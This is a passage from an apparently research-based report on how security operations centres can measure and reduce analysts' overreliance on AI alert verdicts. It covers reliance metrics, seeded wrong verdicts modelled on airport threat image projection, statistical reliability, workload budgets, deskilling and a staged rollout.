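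*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that separate the AI's helpful influence from its harmful influence. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which an analyst corrects wrong first verdicts after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which the analyst keeps correct first verdicts after receiving wrong advice.

| Measure | Calculation | What the SOC must know |
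|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final verdicts that match the AI's ÷ all final verdicts | AI's verdict, analyst's final verdict |
| Agreement when the AI is right, and when it is wrong | The same calculation for each group of alerts | AI's verdict, analyst's final verdict, correct answer |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's verdict ÷ first verdicts that differed from it | AI's verdict, analyst's first and final verdicts |
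| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first verdicts corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first verdicts that met right advice | AI's verdict, analyst's first and final verdicts, correct answer |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first verdicts kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first verdicts that met wrong advice | AI's verdict, analyst's first and final verdicts, correct answer |

For example, suppose an analyst judges 1,000 alerts before seeing the verdicts of an AI that is wrong on 50 of them. On 100 alerts, the analyst is wrong at first and the AI is right. The analyst corrects 70 of these, so relative AI reliance is 70%. On 30 alerts, the analyst is right at first and the AI is wrong. The analyst keeps the correct verdict on 24 of these, so relative self-reliance is 80%. In total, the analyst switches on 76 of the 130 disagreements, a switch fraction of 58%. On the AI's other 20 errors,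 the analyst has already made the same mistake and doesn't correct it.

This analyst accepts 26 of the 50 wrong verdicts (52%), but would have been wrong on 20 of those 26 without the AI. Better training in spotting attacks might therefore help more than warnings about automation bias. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases from their measures, as does *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), because nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed with the AI was relying on it. A SOC should still count them because the attacks got through.

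The two relative measures need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then see an AI's answer and decide again. Without AI explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. People therefore switched to the AI's answer in 28% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong and 30% of those where it was right. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but someone who switched at random would have done about as well. When the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, the switching rates were 31% and 39%, a larger gap that suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

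Subtracting one switching rate from the other gives a simple check:

discernment = relative AI reliance − (1 − relative self-reliance).

This measure is zero for someone who switches to the AI's answer at random and 100% for someone who always switches when the AI is right and never when it is wrong. In the hotel experiment, it was about 2% without explanations and 8% with them.

Live work rarely supplies all the data. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, but a SOC has these answers only if it uses a judge-first design on at least some alerts. The correct answer is even harder to obtain. If a SOC reviews only the verdicts that analysts override, it learns how many overrides were mistaken but not how many wrong verdicts analysts accepted. To learn both, it would have to re-examine a random sample of overridden and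 accepted verdicts. Even then, the AI would have been wrong on few of the sampled alerts.

### When agreement rises but discernment does not

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they recognize when they should. An experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows why the distinction matters. They asked 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the listings. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

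| | Overall verdict only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 65% | 74% |
| Accepted its advice when it was right | 68% | 77% |
| Accepted its advice when it was wrong | 56% | 65% |
| Judged the price correctly | 62% | 67% |

People with the fuller display followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The gap between how often they accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice was about 12 points with the overall verdict only and 13 points with the fuller display, so they were barely better at recognising wrong advice. Their accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. If it had been right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would have made them about 56% accurate with either display.

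The evidence that people accepted more advice is weaker for wrong advice than for right advice, because only a quarter of the listings had wrong advice. The differences among the four groups on those listings could be due to chance. But when the researchers pooled the groups, showing the separate assessments lowered the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 42% to 36%, a statistically significant drop. The display was most persuasive when the two assessments agreed, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases.

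After a SOC redesigns its triage screen, accuracy may rise simply because analysts accept more of the AI's verdicts. The SOC could wrongly conclude that they have become better at checking the AI.

### Seeding wrong verdicts

A SOC can create the missing data by seeding wrong AI verdicts. The team takes an alert from a finished investigation, so that it knows the correct verdict. It then attaches the opposite verdict with an explanation that supports it, as Bono did with the planted emails. The team puts the alert in an analyst's normal queue, and the system records whether the analyst overrides the verdict.

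The queue also needs seeded cases in which a surprising verdict is right. Otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by overriding anything that looked odd. Some analysts should also judge the same alerts without seeing an AI verdict. Without that comparison, a SOC would blame the AI for mistakes that people make anyway. In the phishing trial, some analysts missed the planted attacks even when they saw no verdict.

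Airports have tested their staff in a similar way for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the American aviation regulator was introducing threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns and other threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it had projected one. If so, they examine the bag again without the projected image.

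The practice addresses a problem SOCs also have, which is that people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In a video surveillance simulation described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), participants missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. Projected threats make targets more common and give screeners feedback they almost never get from real work.

### Do projected threats improve detection?

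Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, during which the share that screeners caught rose. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, but they may also have learned to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. All the screeners worked with projected threats, so we can't tell from the data how they would have performed without them.

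Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) write in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that projection improves detection, but they cite earlier research for this and did not test it themselves. The benefit is plausible, given how people respond to rare targets. These two studies are better evidence that the tests measure a real skill than that the tests improve it.

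The best evidence for the tests comes from covert checks, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 such checks with screeners' scores on projected threats. Screeners caught 79% of the items on average. The odds of catching an item were about 1.5 times as high for screeners who scored one standard deviation higher, which would raise a typical screener's detection rate from 79% to roughly 85%.

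Screeners scored higher on projected threats than in the covert checks, so a screener who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones. Some of the projected images are too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues tested 83 screeners on images from an airport and found that about one in six of the images looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimate that removing the badly aligned images would raise the share of projected threats that screeners miss from 11.7% to 12.8%. Analysts could likewise recognize a seeded alert by an old timestamp or an account that belongs to nobody.

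Projected threats in airports test whether a screener can find a threat unaided, whereas seeded verdicts test whether an analyst can resist wrong advice. Seeded errors also make the AI appear less reliable. If an analyst sees 970 "benign" verdicts, one of which is wrong, and the SOC adds 30 seeded errors, the share of wrong verdicts rises from 0.1% to 3.1%. An analyst who adapts to that higher rate will check more carefully, but may also reject more correct verdicts. The SOC should therefore track both wrong verdicts accepted and correct verdicts rejected when it starts seeding.

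### Twenty cases are too few to judge a person

If an analyst catches 10 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is roughly 30% to 70%. Quadrupling the number of cases only halves its width, so 40 catches out of 80 would still leave a range of about 39% to 61%.

Rankings are even less trustworthy. If ten analysts all have a true catch rate of 54%, the average for the phishing trial's planted misses, and each gets 20 cases, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 34 points through chance alone. In the used-car experiment, participants' accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points when each person answers 16 questions, so a ranking of the participants would have reflected luck.

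Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected threats a fair score requires. They use a statistic called reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. Reliability rises with the number of cases according to the Spearman–Brown formula,

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of the existing test and k is how many times longer the new test is. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average screener caught fewer than 90% of them. Putting k = 0.2 into the formula shows that 20 threats would give a reliability of only about 0.32, so some two-thirds of the variation between scores would be noise.

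A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but the usual advice is to require at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job. Reaching 0.8 at the airport took between 159 and 324 projected threats per screener in each half-year. The number rose as the average score approached 100%, because a test almost everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from excellent ones. By the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few projected threats to reach 0.8.

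A SOC would accumulate cases far more slowly than an airport. An analyst who spends 15 minutes on each alert gets through 32 in an eight-hour shift. If 3% of alerts are seeded, the analyst sees about one seeded alert a shift, or 20 a month. Reaching 100 would take about five months and 200 about ten, and by then the AI may have changed, along with the analyst's habits. The number needed for a reliable measurement will differ in a SOC, because reliability depends on how much analysts differ from one another.

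Extreme scores are informative even from a smaller sample. An analyst with a true catch rate of 54% would catch four or fewer out of 20 only about once in 500 times. Such a score justifies a conversation and some extra training, but not a penalty.

### Team scores and individual scores

Pooling results across a team solves much of the problem. Ten analysts with 20 seeded cases each provide 200 cases, and if they catch 100 of them, the interval is about 43% to 57%. The SOC can then check whether the team catches more errors after a change to the screen, or fewer after a year of working with the AI. These team-level comparisons also matter most when choosing a workflow, since a new screen or a judge-first rule applies to everyone.

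A team average can hide large differences between analysts. A catch rate of 54% might mean that every analyst catches about half of the AI's errors, or that half the team catches nearly all of them and the other half almost none. Before deciding whether to retrain a few people or change the workflow for everyone, a SOC could check whether individual scores vary much more than chance would explain.

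The plain agreement rate is also more useful for a team than for an individual. A sudden jump after an AI update deserves investigation, though the AI may have improved, the alerts may have become easier, or analysts may have stopped checking. The falling rejection rate among the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study was just as ambiguous. A few dozen seeded errors before and after the update would help the team tell which explanation is right.

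### Overriding the AI to look independent

Analysts who know that managers track their agreement with the AI may override it just to show that they think for themselves. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found this kind of behaviour in a field experiment with 450 remote workers hired to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers could win a contract extension based on feedback from a human resources evaluator. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and performed worse.

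A target for agreement or overrides would make this worse. An analyst told to bring agreement down to 95% could do so by overriding one verdict in 20 at random, and would then be right less often than the AI alone. A SOC can avoid that incentive by scoring analysts on whether their decisions are correct, with credit for accepting right verdicts as well as for rejecting wrong ones.

Better scoring may not fully remove the problem. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog reports that people disregarded AI advice to protect their image even when nobody's opinion of them affected their pay. It is safer to keep individual records of reliance away from colleagues and anyone who decides on promotions, while still letting trainers use them when needed. Almog's participants were not security analysts, who may worry less about appearing to depend on a tool their employer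 requires.

### Comparing analysts who see different alerts

The mix of alerts can change an agreement rate even if analysts behave identically. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of phishing reports but only 85% of cloud login alerts. Two analysts each accept 95% of its correct verdicts and 50% of its wrong ones. If one handles only phishing reports and the other only cloud login alerts, their agreement rates are 94.6% and 88.3%. A manager might conclude that the phishing analyst is careless or that the cloud analyst is stubborn, when the two are equally good at their jobs.

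In the used-car experiment, accuracy varied greatly from one listing to another, but practically no differences between people remained once the statistical model accounted for the listings and a few background traits such as expertise. Professional analysts probably differ more than car buyers do. Still, a SOC that doesn't account for which alerts each analyst handled could easily judge someone to be weak when the alerts on their night shift were difficult.

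Comparing analysts' agreement rates within each type of alert is fairer, provided there are enough alerts of each type. A SOC can also assign alerts at random within a shift, or give everyone the same seeded cases. Identical cases allow the fairest comparison, but analysts may warn each other about them. Drawing cases of similar difficulty from a larger pool reduces that risk.

### Keeping a test from becoming an incident

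Seeding could do serious damage if the team ran it carelessly. Changing the AI's verdict on a live attack to "benign" could lead an analyst to close the alert while the intruder was still active. A seeded "malicious" verdict on a harmless alert could lead someone to disconnect a working server. Even a safe test takes an analyst's attention away from real alerts.

The SOC should therefore seed only copies of alerts from finished investigations, or staged activity on accounts it controls, and never alter the verdict on an open alert. The software has to intercept any response to a seeded alert before it reaches a real machine. Following the example of airports, the system should reveal the test and remove it from the queue as soon as the analyst decides. The SOC also needs to keep seeded verdicts out of its case history and the AI's training data, where they could mislead the AI or another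 analyst months later. It makes sense to suspend seeding during a major incident.

Revealing which alerts are tests can make analysts less careful with real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system projected no threat. Similarly, an analyst who suspects an attack could relax after learning that the alert is not a test. The message for a real alert should make clear that the investigation is still open. Airports also keep running covert checks with real objects, partly so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

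### Whether monitoring damages trust

Analysts may feel that a manager who plants wrong verdicts is trying to catch them out. If that makes them stop reporting their own mistakes, the SOC could lose more than it gains from the tests. The airport screeners knew that projected threats measured their performance, and a SOC can likewise tell analysts that it plants wrong verdicts without revealing which alerts are tests.

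How a SOC responds to test scores is likely to matter more than the tests themselves. European rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Penalties are hard to justify in a SOC, where scores will usually be based on too few cases. They may also fail to address the cause of overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional, and people who don't notice that they are deferring to the AI can't just decide to stop.

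Researchers who study airport screening expect feedback to motivate screeners, mainly because studies of other jobs have found that it motivates workers. Neither airport study described here measured whether monitoring affected screeners' trust in their employer. A SOC could start with team results, from which it can learn most of what it needs to know about the workflow, and add individual scores later if analysts would find them useful for training.

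### Does feedback change how people rely on AI?

Feedback on a person's own mistakes can change reliance for better or worse. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logical reasoning questions with advice from an AI. People who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. Some participants first completed a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained any mistakes they had made.

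The tutorial gave people a more accurate view of their own ability. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. Those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and gave worse answers. He et al. suggest that learning how well they had done may have made these people feel superior to the AI. Across all participants, the improvement in reliance and performance was small enough to be due to chance.

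The tutorial concerned people's own answers, not their rate of agreement with the AI, so it is only indirect evidence about agreement reports. But it gives a SOC reason to be careful with praise, because an analyst who hears only that they caught 18 of 20 AI errors may start to override correct verdicts too. Feedback should cover both the correct verdicts the analyst rejected and the wrong ones they accepted.

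Telling an analyst that they agree with the AI 98% of the time, compared with a team average of 93%, doesn't show them what to correct. They could reach the average by reading the evidence more carefully or by overriding a few more verdicts at random. Feedback on a seeded case can point to the log entry that contradicted the AI's verdict, so the analyst can look for similar entries in the next alert of that kind.

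## Which of these designs do security teams use, and what do they cost?

Most security teams that use AI have people check some of its work, but no survey described here measured how many use any of the four designs. The closest practices in the surveys are periodic reviews, running the AI alongside older tools, and asking a colleague to check a decision. For a SOC that receives 3,000 alerts a day and lets AI close 90% of them, auditing 5% of those closed alerts adds almost 50% to the analysts' queue. Second reviews of disagreements add roughly 7% to 35%, and tracking agreement adds very little.

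### What practitioners recommend and what they do

Thurner and colleagues interviewed their 25 practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026. Each practitioner sketched a SOC workflow that used a language model, then rated five risks that the researchers had chosen: false output, bias, declining performance, data leaks and overreliance. Overreliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews. Participants blamed it mostly on people and working conditions, and named seven factors. The interviews did not test the four designs, so the last column of the table is an inference.

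| Factor | Practitioners' explanation | Possible effect of the four designs |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Less experienced analysts trust suggestions more | A senior second reviewer can correct them |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | Judging first keeps analysts in practice |
| Normalisation | Growing trust turns into uncritical acceptance | Seeded errors can reveal the change |
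| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut | Extra steps may make this worse |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired people evaluate less critically | Extra steps may make this worse |
| Presentation bias | A wrong explanation can still be coherent | Judging first delays the explanation |
| Identification | Sharing a decision with an AI makes people feel less accountable | A recorded first verdict shows what the analyst thought |

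Of the four designs, only disagreement routing closely resembles any of the countermeasures that participants suggested. The similar ones were human review of the AI's output, the "four-eyes principle" (two people must approve something) and using a second model to check the first. None of these is triggered by a disagreement. The participant who described the four-eyes principle was talking about approving a playbook (a written procedure for handling incidents), not about deciding an alert. Judging first, random audits and tracking agreement are not among the suggestions. Some of these SOCs may still use them, since the researchers asked open questions rather than going through a checklist of designs.

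Participants often recommended safeguards that they had not deployed. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported using it. Several suggested training a model on security data, but nobody had done it. Participants did describe human review as standing practice, though a few admitted that they did not always check the AI's output. One SOC manager predicted that people would skip a review because the AI had been working well, then skip it again, until the AI was making decisions without anyone noticing.

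### A preference for all or nothing

Analysts may not welcome designs in which they share a decision with an AI. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured either fully human or fully automated handling and showed little interest in anything in between.

Judge-first and disagreement routing both fall in between, because a person and an AI decide the same alert. Automatic closure with an audit fits the analysts' preference better, because the AI handles one group of alerts alone and people handle the rest. The audit is ordinary human investigation of a random sample. A SOC could also hide the AI's verdict on the alerts the AI passes to people, an approach that lost little accuracy in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

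Analysts who resent a step may do it carelessly, though their dislike of a design is not evidence that it works badly. Tilbury and Flowerday advise introducing automation gradually so that analysts accept it.

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted AI to assist people rather than replace them, which seems to conflict with the larger survey. But the interviews were about language models, which participants considered unreliable for core security decisions, while the survey asked about automation more broadly. People may want to keep a task entirely to themselves until they trust the tool, and then be happy to hand it over completely.

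### How widely SOCs use AI

Security vendors sponsored all the adoption surveys described here, and several of those vendors sell AI for SOCs. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 people who work in security operations, run by the training organisation SANS and sponsored by the security company Horizon3.ai. AI was part of a defined SOC workflow for 36% of respondents, and another 43% used it outside one. A SOC can't easily enforce a judge-first rule, or calculate how often analysts and the AI agree, when analysts consult the AI informally and nothing records its verdict.

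Estimates of how many SOCs rely on AI vary with the question asked. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of 250 respondents run AI in their SOC and 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, sponsored that survey. In a survey by Dropzone AI, a competitor, 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations, according to *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026). An AI can investigate autonomously and still leave the verdict to a person.

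The best-known figure on AI acting alone in SOCs, 14%, comes from Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) and also appears on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries. Fourteen percent said that AI in their SOC could act independently, including taking some remediation actions, such as cutting a machine off from the network. Another 70% required human approval for the AI's actions, and 13% let it only recommend. None of these figures shows how many SOCs let AI close alerts without a person seeing them. That share could be higher than 14%, because closing an alert causes no immediate disruption.

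Among chief information security officers, 18% told Darktrace that their AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. The two groups may work at different organisations, but executives may also overestimate how automated their SOCs are.

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) comes closest to measuring how teams check their AI. Its 536 respondents were all at organisations that were using AI or planning to. The security company Backslash sponsored the survey, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security. To validate AI, 52% of respondents conducted periodic reviews, 49% examined incidents afterwards, and 41% ran AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems. The periodic reviews could include random audits, but the survey had no question about how teams chose what to review. The parallel runs resemble shadow mode, but they compare the AI with other software, not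 necessarily with an analyst's verdict.

Only 25% tracked recall, while 45% tracked savings of time and money. Many SOCs could therefore report that their AI saves work without knowing how many attacks it misses. About two-thirds said AI guidance had misled their team at least once in the past year, a figure that includes only the mistakes somebody noticed.

### A daily budget for 3,000 alerts

The budget below is based on 2.4 minutes of review per alert, slightly more than the 2.0 to 2.3 minutes per email that analysts averaged in Bono's phishing trial. Many alerts take far longer to review than an email, so the last column uses 15 minutes. The AI closes 2,700 of the 3,000 alerts and passes the other 300 to analysts.

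| Work | Alerts a day | Hours at 2.4 minutes | Hours at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alert | 3,000 | 120 | 750 |
| Review only the alerts the AI doesn't close | 300 | 12 | 75 |
| Audit 5% of closures | 135 | 5.4 | 34 |
| Second review if 7% of verdicts differ | 21 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Second review if 35% of verdicts differ | 105 | 4.2 | 26 |
| Seeded cases at 3% of the queue | 9 | 0.4 | 2 |

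The two disagreement rates come from the university SOC, where analysts had seen the AI's output, and from the worked example of reported emails, where they had not. Second reviews also tend to need senior staff, so they cost more per hour than ordinary triage.

Having analysts judge first adds no alerts, but it may slow them down. The only measured difference comes from medicine, where physicians took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The same delay on all 300 alerts would add 4.8 hours a day. Requiring a first verdict on only 30 alerts, chosen at random, would add about half an hour.

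Three analysts working eight-hour shifts have 24 hours between them. The 300 alerts at 2.4 minutes each, the audit, a judge-first sample of 30, the smaller number of second reviews and the seeded cases take about 19 hours. That leaves five hours for meetings, handovers and any alert that turns into an incident. If the SOC requires a first verdict on every alert and disagreements rise to 35%, the work takes about 27 hours and the SOC needs a fourth analyst.

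Two analysts using the same package have time to audit only about 57 closures a day. If they went a month without finding a missed attack, up to about 140 attacks could still have gone unnoticed, compared with 60 for the full audit. One analyst could not finish even the 300 alerts.

If each alert takes 15 minutes, the package requires 15 analysts instead of three. Auditing 135 closures takes 45% as long as reviewing 300 alerts, however long each alert takes. A SOC that knows the length of its queue can therefore estimate the relative time an audit would take without timing its analysts.

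The result depends much more on how many alerts the AI closes. At Sophos, the AACT system cut the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61%. The same cut would reduce 3,000 alerts to 1,170, which would take about 47 hours to read at 2.4 minutes each.

Few organisations receive 3,000 alerts a day. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) gives a daily average of 3,181 for companies with at least 20,000 employees and 960 for all respondents. In Prophet Security's 2026 survey, the median organisation received about 100. At 2.4 minutes per alert, a SOC could read all 100 in four hours and would have much less reason to let AI close alerts without human review. At 15 minutes per alert, reading them all would take 25 hours, so there would again be a strong reason to close some automatically.

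Many SOCs currently don't review every alert. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites an earlier SANS survey in which two-thirds of teams could not keep up with their alerts. In Dropzone AI's survey, 55% of alerts were never investigated. Even an imperfect AI can reduce missed attacks if it closes alerts that nobody would have opened. It does harm if it also closes alerts that analysts would have read, or if managers cut staff because the queue is shorter.

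### What happens during a surge

Suppose alerts double to 6,000 in a day, perhaps because attackers have started exploiting a newly published flaw. If the AI still closes 90%, reviewing the rest takes 24 hours at 2.4 minutes per alert, which is all the time three analysts have. Auditing 5% of the closed alerts would take another 11 hours. If the new alerts are unfamiliar and the AI closes only 80%, reviewing the rest takes 48 hours.

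Analysts under sustained pressure devise their own shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the severity scores that tools assign. A surge in alerts therefore makes overreliance more likely just when analysts have the least time for the extra checks.

Second reviews are the design most likely to cause dangerous delays. According to a CrowdStrike figure cited in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026), criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine. One reviewer could settle about 12 disagreements in that time. If 105 arrived together, the last would wait more than four hours.

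Badlani and Bansal, who work in security at the software companies Figma and Webflow, suggest deciding what to automate by how easily someone can undo it. An AI could gather evidence immediately, while a person would have to approve disconnecting a production server. How easily an action can be undone also depends on the organisation. Revoking a login is a minor nuisance if software issues a new one automatically, but a serious interruption if the replacement takes two working days. A SOC that knows which actions it can easily undo could take them while a second review is pending.

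No source here tests which checks a SOC should drop first in a surge. Seeded cases are an obvious candidate. The audit can also be postponed, but the SOC should still draw the random sample that day and save it for later review. Otherwise the audit would miss closures made under the most unusual conditions, which may contain the most mistakes.

Letting the AI close alerts it is less certain about is the riskiest way to save time. It would shorten the queue immediately, but an attacker may have caused the surge to hide something else, and the AI's past accuracy may not apply to a new kind of alert. Leaving the excess alerts open and marked as unread is safer, because a later alert can still lead someone back to them.

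### Do analysts lose the skills they need to check the AI?

Every design except the plain agreement rate relies on people who can recognise an attack without AI. If AI does most of the routine triage, experienced analysts may lose that skill and new ones may never develop it. This concern is plausible and widespread, but none of the studies described here measured SOC analysts' unaided accuracy before and after months of working with AI.

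The evidence from security is mostly observation and opinion. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of SOC training, notes that analysts can lose their skill with particular tools when they stop using them, for example after changing jobs. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared the problem to fewer people knowing how to read a paper map. A respondent to the SANS AI survey described treating AI as a "digital intern" whose work the team checks, and warned that people who don't practise the work won't be able to take over when the AI fails.

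Swimlane, which sells AI for SOCs, surveyed 500 security professionals and leaders at organisations that use it. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills. Their job satisfaction was almost the same as that of people who said AI had helped them develop, so a SOC can't expect to detect the problem from falling morale. It may not be able to detect it from low self-confidence either. 92% of respondents were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but in Bono's trial, 46% of the analysts who saw a planted wrong "benign" verdict accepted it.

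Research outside security gives more direct support. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies, mostly from other fields, that link sustained AI use to weaker skills, less critical thinking and reduced vigilance. It also warns that some users may never develop the expertise to take over from an AI. How quickly these effects would appear in a SOC is unknown.

New analysts are probably at greater risk than experienced ones, because many analysts learn the job by doing routine triage. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes a concern that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge reported in 1983, that former manual operators who supervise automated systems rely on skills that later generations won't have. In Swimlane's survey, 37% of respondents expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs, and another 10% expected fewer chances for junior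 analysts to gain experience.

AI can also speed up training. One security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues reported that new employees settled in much faster with an AI system that generates training material and tests their skills. This report doesn't show whether those employees could later work without AI.

*AI as Teammate* (2026) describes the remedy for deskilling in medical training as straightforward in principle: restore the practice that AI displaced. Badlani and Bansal similarly recommend that analysts periodically work on raw alerts, and that the alerts reaching them include a representative sample of those the AI has handled. They report from experience, not from a test, that teams that keep this up tend to notice changes in the AI's performance earlier.

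Unaided practice would probably help analysts keep using their search tools and remember what normal activity looks like. It may do less to help them recognise attacks, because even analysts who audit closures every day may go months without seeing an attack. Useful practice therefore needs seeded attacks, with feedback on what the analyst missed. Two hours a week would take up 5% of a 40-hour week and allow about eight 15-minute investigations.

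A SOC could check whether the practice works by testing analysts without AI every few months. *AI as Teammate* notes that assessments can reveal deskilling because deskilled people perform worse on tasks they could once do. Letting analysts see the AI's verdict during an assessment might hide the decline.

### Combining the designs in stages

The sequence below is a proposal. Badlani and Bansal recommend starting in shadow mode and letting the AI act alone on one type of alert at a time, but no source described here has tested the whole sequence.

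1. **Measure before showing anything.** The AI runs in shadow mode while analysts judge alerts without seeing its verdicts. At 2.4 minutes each, three analysts can judge at most 600 alerts a day, so a large SOC should include a random sample of each type. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, they will see one about every 17 days, so the SOC also needs seeded attacks to estimate the AI's recall.
2. **Let the AI advise.** Analysts record a verdict before seeing the AI's, and disagreements go to a second reviewer. The AI closes nothing yet. The SOC learns how often analysts correct the AI, how often the AI corrects them, and how much work the disagreements cause.
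3. **Let the AI close some types of alert.** The SOC starts with types on which the AI has caught nearly all of a large number of known attacks and a missed attack would do limited damage. It audits a large share of these closures at first, and reduces the share as clean checks accumulate. Judging first continues on a random sample of the alerts that still reach analysts.
4. **Keep testing.** The SOC seeds wrong verdicts to measure how often the team accepts them, and gives analysts regular unaided practice. After a major update to the AI, automatic closure stops until the new version has passed the earlier tests.

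The order matters because each stage supplies information the next one needs. A SOC that begins with automatic closure has no record of how its analysts judged those alerts without AI. If it adds judge-first later, the analysts may already be used to following the AI's verdicts.

Automatic closure can increase the share of attacks among the alerts analysts review. If 30 of the 3,000 alerts are attacks and 27 of those are among the 300 the AI passes to analysts, attacks make up 9% of the queue instead of 1%. Analysts may then find attacks more easily because they are less rare.

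A gradual introduction could also increase overreliance. The university SOC developed its Companion through more than a year of fieldwork and invited analysts to use it in the last four months. Banstola and colleagues found that the more analysts shaped the Companion's behaviour, the more comfortable they became trusting its output. That trust is useful if their changes made the Companion more accurate, but people may also check a tool less carefully because they helped build it. The SOC should therefore test analysts with seeded errors at every stage where they can see the AI's verdicts.
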